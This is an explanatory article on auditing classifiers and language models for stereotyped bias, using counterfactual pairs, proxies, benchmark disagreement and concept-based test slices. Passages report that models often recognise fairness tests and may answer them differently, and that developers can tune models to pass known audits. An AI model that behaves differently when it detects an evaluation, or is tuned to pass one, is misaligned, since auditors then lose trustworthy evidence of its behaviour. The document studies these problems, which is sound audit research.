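# Auditing classifiers for stereotyped behaviour with test data described by concepts

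## What a stereotyped classifier is and how an audit can describe its test data

Auditing a classifier for stereotyped behaviour means testing whether the labels it gives people depend on traits such as age or sex when they should not. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as loan applicants into likely and unlikely payers, or photographs by what they show. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, writes this as Ŷ = f(X), where X is the information available about an item, f is the classifier and Ŷ is its guess at the true answer, Y, which is unknown at the time. Developers seldom write f by hand. They collect examples with known answers and use a learning algorithm to fit a function to them. The function typically computes a score for each item and answers "yes" when the score passes a threshold. A language model also works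 as a classifier when somebody asks it a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether to invite an applicant for interview.

A protected attribute is a trait on which a decision should not improperly depend. Which traits are protected depends on the law. For employment in the United States, they include race, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and age from forty upwards, according to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary from the research centre J-PAL. Technical papers often use the term "sensitive attribute" instead. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 245 articles, found that later work had widened the idea to traits such as income.

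In an invented example, a hospital uses a photo tagger to label pictures of its staff "doctor" or "nurse". An employee notices that the tagger often labels women in white coats "nurse" and suspects that it is basing its labels on sex. If so, this would be stereotyped behaviour, which means treating a person according to what people associate with their group when the evidence relevant to the task does not warrant it. A badge that reads "surgeon" is relevant evidence, so the tagger is not stereotyping if it labels a picture "doctor" whenever it detects such a badge, even if more men than women wear one. It probably is stereotyping if it labels a woman wearing the badge "nurse".

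To check a classifier for stereotyped behaviour, an auditor has to specify which pictures to test it on. Concepts are properties of the data that a person can name and recognise, such as "elderly", "smiling" and "wearing a white coat". A slice is the part of a test set that satisfies a stated condition, such as all the pictures of women in white coats. The auditor can write this condition in concepts, for a concept-level test, or in the raw inputs that the model receives (table columns, words or pixels), for an input-level test. The drawback of concepts is that they require a concept labeller, a person or model that decides which pictures fit.

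### Disparity, encoding and reliance

An audit of the tagger could turn up any of these:

- A disparity, which is a difference in outputs or error rates between two groups. The tagger labels 69 percent of the men "doctor" and 33 percent of the women.
- Encoding, which is the presence in the model's internal state of information from which the attribute can be predicted. From the numbers that the tagger computes on its way to a label, an auditor can work out whether the picture shows a man or a woman.
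- Reliance, which is the dependence of the output on the attribute. Had the same person in the same coat and corridor been a woman and not a man, the label would have changed from "doctor" to "nurse".

Disparities are the easiest to compute. Suppose the invented test set holds 200 men and 200 women, with these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the test set | 120 | 80 |
| Doctors labelled "doctor" | 114 | 60 |
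| Nurses in the test set | 80 | 120 |
| Nurses labelled "doctor" | 24 | 6 |

Write S₁ for the slice of men, S₂ for the slice of women, and 1 for the label "doctor". The difference in positive rates is

P(Ŷ = 1 | S₁) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S₂) = 138/200 − 66/200 = 0.36

and the difference in accuracy is

P(Ŷ = Y | S₁) − P(Ŷ = Y | S₂) = 170/200 − 174/200 = −0.02.

These two numbers suggest opposite conclusions, and neither is much use alone. A tagger that made no mistakes would still show a gap of 0.20 in positive rates, because more of the men than of the women in this test set are doctors. The accuracy gap is close to zero because the tagger makes nearly as many mistakes about women as about men, and accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of the mistakes. In 24 of its 30 errors about men, the tagger labels a nurse as a doctor, and in 20 of its 26 errors about women, it labels a doctor as a nurse.

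A third criterion, separation, catches this. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S₁) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S₂)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S₁) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S₂)

The tagger fails both comparisons. It correctly labels 95 percent of the male doctors "doctor" but only 75 percent of the female doctors, and it wrongly labels 30 percent of the male nurses "doctor" but only 5 percent of the female nurses.

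*Classification* discusses a criticism of separation. When the share of people whose true answer is positive (here, the share who really are doctors) differs between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal can make the predictor worse for some group. The chapter responds that a violation at least shows whom the mistakes harm. Separation also depends on Y being correct. If the people who labelled the hospital's test pictures had guessed each job from the person's sex, a tagger that copied their guesses would still satisfy separation.

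An auditor can also compare only men and women who share some other property, such as wearing a white coat, but the choice of property can hide the problem. An employer could shut out one group by demanding more education than the job needs, and an auditor who compared only well-educated applicants would then find nothing wrong. Comparing only people in white coats could hide the problem in the same way if the hospital gives the coats more readily to men.

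Encoding is common and by itself proves little. Many features that each correlate slightly with sex can together predict it well, and the textbook's examples include browsing histories and photographs of the retina. Deleting the attribute therefore does not help, because a classifier trained without the sex column will use what the chapter calls a redundant encoding in the remaining columns and learn essentially the same function. Features that carry information about a protected attribute without naming it are called proxies. A photograph has no sex column to delete, but it can contain proxies such as hair, jewellery and height relative to a door frame.

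Reliance is closest to what the communications office suspects, but a disparity does not establish it. The female doctors in the test set may have been photographed without their coats more often, and the tagger may have been responding to the coats. Reliance is also not always a stereotype, since medical treatment sometimes depends on race for legitimate reasons. To show reliance, the auditor has to change the attribute and keep everything else fixed. Social scientists worked out how to do that with human decision makers long before anyone tried it on software.

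### From matched applicants to matched inputs

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) recount in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination that no statute yet forbade. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which people looked for homes and recorded how sellers and landlords treated them. The method spread to other markets. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the fairness textbook, describes a study by Ayres and Siegelman, who sent 38 testers in pairs to about 150 car dealerships. The testers in each pair differed in race or sex but were similar in age and education, wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and bargained from a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men did.

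But two human testers always differ in more than one way, and they know what the study is for. Using fictitious written applications avoids both problems. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got about one for every 15.

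The researchers first picked names that were statistically distinctive in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would assume a person with each name to be. Maurice and Jerome passed the first check but failed the second, so the researchers dropped them. They needed evidence that a name, which is a raw input, would stand for perceived race, which is a concept.

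But a name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that class explained their result, though the debate has continued. *Testing discrimination in practice* treats such experiments as tests of "blindness", or whether the decision maker directly uses the attribute. The matched résumés also hold simple proxies such as neighbourhood constant, so according to the chapter they probably understate how much irrelevant traits affect callbacks in real life. The chapter also cautions that passing such a test does not establish fairness.

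The largest of these experiments shows why the choice of slice matters. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap by sex was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but that average hid differences between companies. Some favoured men and others women, and the gap's standard deviation across companies was 2.7 percentage points.

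In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They noted that the housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, while an audit of an algorithm usually targets one particular system. According to Vecchione and colleagues, people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including studies in which nobody manipulates anything.

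The matched-résumé design carries over to language models almost unchanged. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on a callback. Two items meant to differ in only one attribute form a counterfactual pair, and only pairs that receive different answers are informative. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, just the White-sounding name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and just the Black-sounding name in 443. Over 24,024 pairs, the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The same model favoured men by 1.92 points. None of the later models significantly favoured White-sounding or male names, and most leaned towards Black-sounding or female ones.

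Newer models may still favour men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older language models to estimate a salary for matched versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by roughly 1 to 3 percent. Besides the names, the résumés differed in their adjectives, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and this wording accounted for a good part of the gap. So the studies differ in the models they tested, the output they measured and how the text indicated that someone was male.

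### Access to the model and the language of the test

All of these experiments needed only questions and answers. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for an audit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, in which the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the values the network computes for a given input) and the gradients (how the output would shift if an input or an internal value changed slightly), and can retrain the model.

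They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on the guess. A system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers on the test cases without repairing anything else. One bad answer proves that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of good answers proves that there are none.

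Examining a model's internal state can sometimes provide the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no method could detect from the chatbot's internal state whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample chats. By the same reasoning, if nobody could recover sex from the activations of the hospital's tagger, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't stereotype by sex. But sex probably can be recovered when the images are photographs of people, and Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading internal states are imperfect.

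Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, instead emphasise black-box access, which they regard as the minimum that every auditor should have. The same training data can produce many different models, so only the trained model shows how the system behaves. Query-based tests also still work after the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur add that hiring staff could disguise their preferences during an audit, whereas a model answers an auditor as it would in practice. This holds only if the developer has not tuned the model to the test. They accept that queries are not always sufficient, for instance where the developer's intentions matter. The hospital can use queries to find failures in the tagger, but not to prove that there are none.

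None of this settles whether to state the test in inputs or in concepts. It is easy to run the two questions together, because well-known tools for opening up a network deal in concepts, while swapping a word takes nothing but a query. All four combinations exist:

| | Test stated in raw inputs | Test stated in concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Swap the name on a profile and compare the answers, as Gao and colleagues did | Compare the tagger's "doctor" rates for women and men in white coats |
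| White-box access | Use the gradient to find the pixel changes that turn "doctor" into "nurse" | Train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read "woman" from the tagger's activations |

The wording used to signal a group affects an audit's findings. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

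New York City already requires a concept-level test by law. Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. As Cen and Alur describe the rules, the auditor must at least compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two, normally using records of the tool's past use. The auditor does not have to examine the model's internals. The rules also forbid the auditor to infer an applicant's sex or race, so the comparison leaves out applicants who did not state them. The hospital's auditor has such statements only if the staff records include them. Otherwise, someone has to judge these attributes from each photograph.

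## Tests written on raw inputs and how they mislead

The auditor doesn't have to make that judgement in an input-level test, because its condition is defined only in terms of columns, words or pixels. The auditor copies an input, changes the part that carries the protected attribute, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. This is simplest when the attribute is separate from the rest of the input, as when it has its own column in a table.

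### Flipping a column

Suppose a bank's classifier takes one row of data per loan applicant, and one applicant is 63, earns $40,000 and owes $5,000. The auditor copies that row, changes the age to 35 and leaves the other columns alone. If the classifier rejects the original and accepts the copy, its output depends on age for this applicant.

To state the test for all applicants, write an input as x = (x₁, …, x_d) and let j be the position of the protected column. The classifier f passes if

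f(x) = f(x′) whenever xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j.

Two inputs that differ only in the protected column must get the same output. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) call a pair that violates this condition "responsive". One responsive pair is enough to show that the model is sensitive to the column.

Showing the opposite requires a random sample of pairs. If at least a fraction ε of all pairs is responsive, the chance that a sample of n pairs contains no responsive pair is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, 299 pairs bring that chance below 5 percent, and for ε = 0.001 it takes about 3,000. These sample sizes do not depend on the number of columns in the table or the kind of model the bank uses.

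An auditor who knows more about the model may need fewer queries. A linear classifier multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and checks the sign of the total, so responsive pairs exist exactly when the protected column's weight is not zero. Yadav and colleagues consider an owner who keeps the weights secret but answers each query with a label and the nearest input that would get the other label. The difference between the two inputs is proportional to the weights, so a single query is enough to tell whether the protected column's weight is zero.

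*Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, a tool that generates test rows, and a measure of discrimination based on what happens when only the protected attribute changes. Many later tools search for failures. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes them as taking two rows that differ only in the protected column, altering the other columns in both, and using a score to steer towards pairs that get different outputs. Such a search can find many failures, but an auditor can't infer from their number how common failures are among real applicants.

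### Swapping words

A text has no column for sex or religion, but it often contains words that name a group. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, in *Watching the Watchers*, swapped such words in 2024 to audit four commercial services, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, that score text for hate speech. They worked in four steps:

1. Choose a dominant group as the baseline for each minority group and pair up neutral words for the two. They made 34 pairs, with several words per minority, such as "female", "woman" and "women".
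2. Take sentences that contain one of the words and write a copy with its counterpart. This gave 25,738 sentence pairs from artificial templates and 9,190 from MegaSpeech, a dataset of more varied sentences.
3. Submit both versions and subtract one toxicity score from the other.
4. Average the differences for each group and service, keeping toxic and non-toxic sentences apart.

Most minority words got higher toxicity scores than their majority counterparts, though the differences were fairly small. The bias was strongest for LGBTQ+ people, and it appeared on every service and in every sample. Differences were generally larger in harmless sentences, probably because a hateful sentence scores close to the maximum whichever group it mentions.

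The method assumes that the paired words are neutral and that neither interacts with the rest of the sentence. "American women won the vote in 1920" breaks the second assumption, because the sentence becomes false if the auditor swaps in "men". Hartmann and colleagues therefore used mostly short, explicit statements. The differences still varied more on the MegaSpeech sentences, which contain more context that can interact with the words.

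### Changing pixels and reading saliency maps

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The simplest pixel test covers part of the picture. If covering the badge in a hospital photograph lowers the tagger's score for "doctor" from 0.80 to 0.35, and covering an equally large patch of wall does not change the score, then the tagger relies on the badge in that picture. In a medical example from Yadav and colleagues, an auditor suspects that a model predicts lung cancer partly from pen markings on X-rays.

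A saliency map covers every pixel at once. In this version, which requires white-box access, the auditor computes the derivative of the "doctor" score s(x) with respect to each input number xᵢ and overlays its size, |∂s/∂xᵢ|, on the photograph as brightness. The brightest spots are where a tiny change would move the score most.

### An image has no coordinate for age

The formal condition for a column flip refers to a column j, but a photograph has no single column for age. Age shows in skin, hair, posture and hands, which together take up thousands of pixel values, and a pixel that shows grey hair in one picture may show a wall in the next. An auditor can therefore write the condition for a given set of pixels but not for "elderly".

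Saliency maps do not solve this, because they show which parts of an image affect the label, and the auditor needs to know which property does. If the map is brightest over the face, the tagger may be using the person's age, sex, skin colour, glasses or smile. Covering the face removes all of these together and produces a kind of picture that may not have appeared in training. The auditor can use the gradient to find the smallest pixel change that turns "doctor" into "nurse", but this change is often invisible to a person, in which case it shows that the label is fragile and gives little evidence about the effect of sex.

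*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) argues that changing inputs works well for variables with definite values. Its example is a hiring system that should filter out applicants without a required PhD. An auditor can list the possible levels of education and try each one. Gender is harder to test because a model may infer it from several variables. Photographs are an extreme case of this problem. Image generators can now make a person in a photograph look older, but the audit then depends on how a second model depicts age.

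### Proxies survive the flip

With tabular data, a tester can flip the value in the sex column and check whether the model's prediction changes. A model can pass this test and still treat men and women differently. For example, a linear classifier with a weight of zero on sex always passes, whatever weights it puts on columns that correlate with sex. If the developer removed the sex column before training, the tester has no column to flip.

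Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, illustrate this with an artificial hiring dataset that has just two columns, hair length and work experience. Both correlate with gender, which the model never receives. Instead of flipping a value, they match each woman in the data with a man. They choose the matching that makes the average distance between partners as small as possible, which mathematicians call an optimal transport mapping. If S is the set of women and S′ an equally large set of men, the mapping g pairs them off so as to minimise

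(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ, g(xᵢ)),

where c measures how different two people are. Exact solutions become slow on large datasets, so Black and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the mapping.

They then look at the women who were hired when their partner was not, and at those who were rejected when their partner was hired. In the example, the hired women tended to have much longer hair than the rejected women. The rejected women also had much less work experience than their partners, which suggests a reason for the rejections that an employer might be able to defend. If the two groups of women are the same size, men and women are hired at equal rates, but the model may still be harming one kind of woman and favouring another.

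Matching has limitations too. Someone has to choose c, and Black and colleagues admit that there is no easy way to decide which people count as similar. The method also shows only associations, so they treat its results as a starting point for further investigation. However, they point out that American disparate impact law and British indirect discrimination law do not require a causal link to the protected trait. Flipping a column would miss some of what these laws cover.

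Proxies are also a problem in text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which demographic identity leaked from the prose of de-identified résumés across nine language models. If an auditor swaps only the name on a résumé, the rest of the text may still point to the original group, and the measured gap could be too small.

### Flipped rows can describe people who do not exist

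A flip that changes too little can also raise false alarms. Researchers use the Adult Census Income dataset to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It has a column for sex and another for family relationship, with values such as "Husband" and "Wife". Flipping only the sex of a man listed as "Husband" produces a woman listed as "Husband", a combination that probably doesn't appear in the training data.

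In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) took 100 of the test cases their tool had generated, judged by hand how natural each one was, and adjusted related columns where necessary. One row described a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was listed as a husband. The model predicted a high income for him, but a low one when the researchers changed only his sex, which left a woman listed as a husband. When they made the row realistic by also changing "Husband" to "Wife", the prediction went back to high and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

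The plain flip raised a false alarm in 20.4 percent of the cases that were harmless after adjustment and missed 27.5 percent of those that were discriminatory after adjustment. These rates are rough because the sample is small and the researchers made the adjustments themselves. But the errors go in both directions, so an auditor cannot treat the plain flip's count of discriminatory cases as either a lower or an upper bound.

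Several groups have tried to make the test rows more realistic. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a procedure that flips the protected attribute and then updates the columns that depend on it. *Latent Imitator* (2023) aims for test rows with high "naturalness", meaning their values and correlations resemble the population's. According to *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), unrealistic tests and false positives remain a known difficulty.

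People disagree about which columns to change when they repair a row. Yu and colleagues gave 17 students a man's row with the sex changed and let them alter up to seven features to find a version that the model would treat worse. Nine succeeded. Their classmates judged all the rows realistic, but in half of the 12 reviews they said that a row had moved too far from the original, for instance because the student had changed the person's education. Some students thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife.

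Each additional edit also makes it less clear whether sex or something else changed the prediction. To repair the row, the auditor has to know that a husband is a man, which is knowledge about concepts that the raw column values do not contain.

### The choice of marker decides the result

A text can convey a trait in many ways, and an auditor who swaps words has to pick one. Cyberey and colleagues compared two ways of conveying race in an invented court case. The only evidence was a sentence spoken by the defendant, and the model had to convict or acquit. In the implicit version, the sentence was in either African American Language, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, or mainstream White English. In the explicit version, the prompt stated that the speaker was Black or white. The table gives the conviction rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage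 points.

| Model | Race conveyed by dialect | Race stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 |

An auditor would conclude that Llama-3.1-8B is nearly neutral if the test signalled race through dialect, but far more lenient towards Black defendants if it stated race outright. Switching from dialect to stated race moves Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, from slightly harsher on Black defendants to much more lenient. For decisions on whether to impose the death penalty, the gap changed sign for all four models, though every gap was below two points.

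A likely reason is that the models did not always link a dialect to the group the researchers intended. Cyberey and colleagues found many sentences that a model associated with a group other than the labelled one. They see this as a reason to use steering vectors, which change a concept inside the model rather than in the text.

Results also depend on how strongly a marker signals gender. In another experiment, models judged the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of a "bad" rating was 0.69 points lower for women than for men. With first names that Americans give almost exclusively to girls or to boys, the gap grew to 4.26 points. Adding names that are only mildly typical of one sex reduced it to 0.54 points. A model specialised in finance rated women as worse risks than men when the prompt stated their gender,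 but as better risks when only the name conveyed it.

The problem extends beyond small models like these. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested two small models and the much larger GPT-5.2 on questions about health, salaries and the law. They conveyed race and gender through first names, earlier conversations or explicit statements, and race also through dialect. For each question, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue, then correlated these shifts.

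For cues that conveyed the same group, the shifts correlated at about 0.84 on average between names and explicit statements, but only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The shifts for Black and white users under the same cue correlated at about 0.98. The choice of cue therefore made more difference than the group it conveyed.

In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used a single cue would find a different direction from the one found with most cues in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

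Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race from each prompt. GPT-5.2 recognised a Black user in 99.3 percent of the prompts that stated it but in only 9.7 percent of those in dialect. One of the small models, OLMo2-7B, never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than those of any other model. It may have been responding to the grammar or to the reading level, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations. So a word swap can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to whether the model recognises a group. That is still a harm if the people who write this way are mostly Black, but it isn't evidence that the model stereotypes Black people as such. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately.

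### Ten instruments, ten models

Published bias tests differ in more than their markers, which matters to anyone who uses a score to choose between vendors. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten of these tests and ran them all on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The paper describes these as frontier models, though developers have since released stronger ones. The first round tested for gender bias about 40 occupations, using 268 items, each asked three times. The researchers converted the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the model favoured men or followed the stereotype and a negative score means it favoured women.

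Eight of the ten instruments detected bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, use questions about stereotypes that are so direct that the models nearly always answered neutrally. But the eight instruments' rankings of the models by bias did not agree. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.07, compared with an average of 0.12 for random rankings. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement, but it rules out strong agreement.

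The instruments did not even agree on the direction of the bias, as these average scores show:

| Instrument | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person in free text | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decide whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rate opinions about the workplace | +0.19 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make a yes-or-no decision, with gendered names swapped | 0.00 |
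| Hiring probe | Pick one of two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

Models tended to follow the stereotype when they wrote freely and to favour women when they had to choose. The same happened with social class. In the hiring probe, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, but leaned mildly towards the stereotype when they described people freely.

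Age did not fit this pattern. Models favoured younger candidates on the hiring probe, in line with the stereotype, but leaned against the stereotype on BiasLab. On BBQ, some models followed the stereotype and others went against it, so the average was close to zero although the individual scores were not. Age was also the only trait on which the instruments seemed to agree about the ranking (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but this result rested on just seven models. When the researchers left out the two instruments that hardly varied on age, the agreement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14), and they do not rely on it.

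Two of the three missing models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, have no hiring score because they refused to choose a candidate by age. Claude also refused every hiring question about gender, but only 8 percent of those about class. Guey and colleagues say refusing is arguably the right behaviour here. They propose reporting refusals as a separate outcome, because scoring them as "unbiased" would reward models for not answering.

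The rankings might have disagreed simply because the ten models were too similar to separate, so the researchers added six weaker models. This made some instruments more consistent with themselves, and the reliability of Marked Personas, for example, rose from 0.39 to 0.71. Agreement between instruments did not improve, even among the six weaker models alone. This suggests that the instruments measure different things, and that an auditor should not use a score from any one of them to rank similar models. The study's main weakness is that Guey and colleagues rebuilt the instruments themselves, with only 12 to 40 items each for gender, and did not check their versions against the originals.

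### Question format, option order and abstentions

The rest of the prompt is also raw input, including the order in which it lists the candidates. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. Each had versions that differed only in the person's name. The models rated them one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four at once.

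None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, Black-sounding names had a small advantage in hiring of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, in the same direction as most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the rankings to check whether their method could find them. They recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 positions, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Being first on the list improved a ranking by 0.11 positions, at least comparable to any effect of race or gender in the rankings.

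They also found that models often recognise this kind of test. When asked to describe a request's purpose in their own words, the models identified 89 percent of the undisguised comparisons as checks for fairness or bias. They always ranked the candidates in these comparisons as equal, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so a tie does not show either that a model was hiding a preference or that it had none. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, the models identified it as a fairness test unprompted only 2 percent of the time. The cleanest counterfactual pairs are therefore the easiest to recognise, which is a problem for Cen and Alur's point that a model answers an auditor as it would in practice.

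Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, turned such worries into a protocol. They applied it to "System One" decision models, which write no text but return a choice with a probability for each option, so that software can act on the answer directly, and to several ordinary language models for comparison. The protocol has four main parts:

1. Ask each multiple-choice question twice, with two of the options swapped. If the question compares two sentences, swap the sentences and average the results.
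2. For models that read option labels, change the labels while leaving the text of the options in place.
3. Repeat the run with other random seeds and batch sizes, to measure ordinary noise.
4. Score the model on the options it chose, and again on the probabilities it gave to every option.

Twelve models, one of them in two settings, made 1,638,000 decisions. Swapping the options changed between 0 and 72.6 percent of answers, depending on the model and the topic, whereas repeating the run with another seed changed only 0.52 percent. In one extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B was asked whether the first of two sentences was the more stereotypical, and it almost always answered "yes". It therefore identified the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second, so an auditor who used only one order could have reported either number.

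The fourth step reveals what abstentions can hide. Many BBQ questions do not give enough information to answer, and the right response is to say so. The official score for these questions is

(1 − a) × s,

where a is the share of questions on which the model correctly abstains and s, between −1 and 1, measures how far its other answers follow the stereotype. A model that abstains on 99.5 percent of the questions can score at most 0.005, even if every other answer is a stereotype.

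Jev, a commercial model that companies already use to score job candidates, abstained on 99.5 percent of the test questions. One question asked whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English. Jev abstained with a probability of 0.64, but it gave the remaining 0.36 to the judge and nothing to the cook. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues scored the probabilities instead of the choices, Jev's bias score rose in all eleven categories. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rise was 1.3 points and the largest was 4.7, for age. These rises are small compared with the age score of 52.1 for Clef, a model that chose stereotyped answers. They could still matter to a company that sorts candidates by probability or removes the option to abstain.

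### When input-level tests are enough

Input-level tests still have advantages. They need no labelling and few queries, with 598 for the 299 pairs in the loan example. For tables they are also exact, because a column has definite values and "differs only in age" has one meaning. If a model's output changes between two realistic rows that differ only in age, that proves the model responds to age, and anyone with access to the same model can check it. The tests are also repeatable. When Tonneau and colleagues drew names from three different lists with little overlap, the shifts in the models' answers correlated at about 0.99. Name swaps therefore give a stable measurement of how a model responds to names, although the result may not carry over to dialect.

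An input-level test is enough when the auditor's question is about the input. If the law forbids a bank to use age directly, flipping the age column tests whether its model does so, provided the auditor keeps the rows realistic. The same goes for a suspected proxy with its own column, such as a postcode, and for an object the auditor can cover, such as a badge. A name swap is also a fair test of a system that will receive names in the same field and format, but only of that system. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that clearing a model in one format does not clear it for others. Flips are also useful after each retraining, because the auditor can rerun the same pairs and see whether anything has changed.

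Passing a test written on raw inputs shows only that the model did not respond to this marker, in this format, on these inputs. A hospital auditor can cover the badges in pictures to find out whether an image tagger uses them. But to find out how the tagger treats older women in white coats, the auditor needs pictures of them, and cannot select those pictures with a rule about pixels.

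## Building test slices from concepts

To test the hospital's tagger on women in white coats, an auditor would take these steps:

1. Name the protected concept, here "woman" as opposed to "man".
2. Name the task-relevant concepts, meaning visible evidence that ought to affect the label, such as a white coat or a badge.
3. Choose a concept labeller and have it mark every test picture for each concept, without access to the tagger's output.
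4. Form slices that differ in the protected concept but agree on the task-relevant ones, such as women in white coats and men in white coats.
5. Run the tagger on the pictures and compute how often it says "doctor" in each slice, or how often it is wrong.
6. Subtract one rate from the other and state how much of the difference could be due to chance.

The result depends on the labeller in step 3, and the slices in step 4 have to contain enough pictures.

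### Gender Shades and what followed

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, ran a well-known early test of this kind on commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that label a face "male" or "female". They needed new test data because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of the people in one US government benchmark. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Three annotators labelled each person's gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. This gave four slices, with the following error rates in percent:

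| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The services' overall error rates, between 6.3 and 12.1 percent, did not reveal this. Picture quality was a possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which had comparable resolution and included people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service got 23.8 percent of the darker women wrong and made no other errors. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, and a service with a true error rate of 10 percent could make no mistakes on so few, though even 10 percent would be less than half the rate for darker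 women.

The study showed a disparity but did not identify its cause. Buolamwini and Gebru note that skin tone may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

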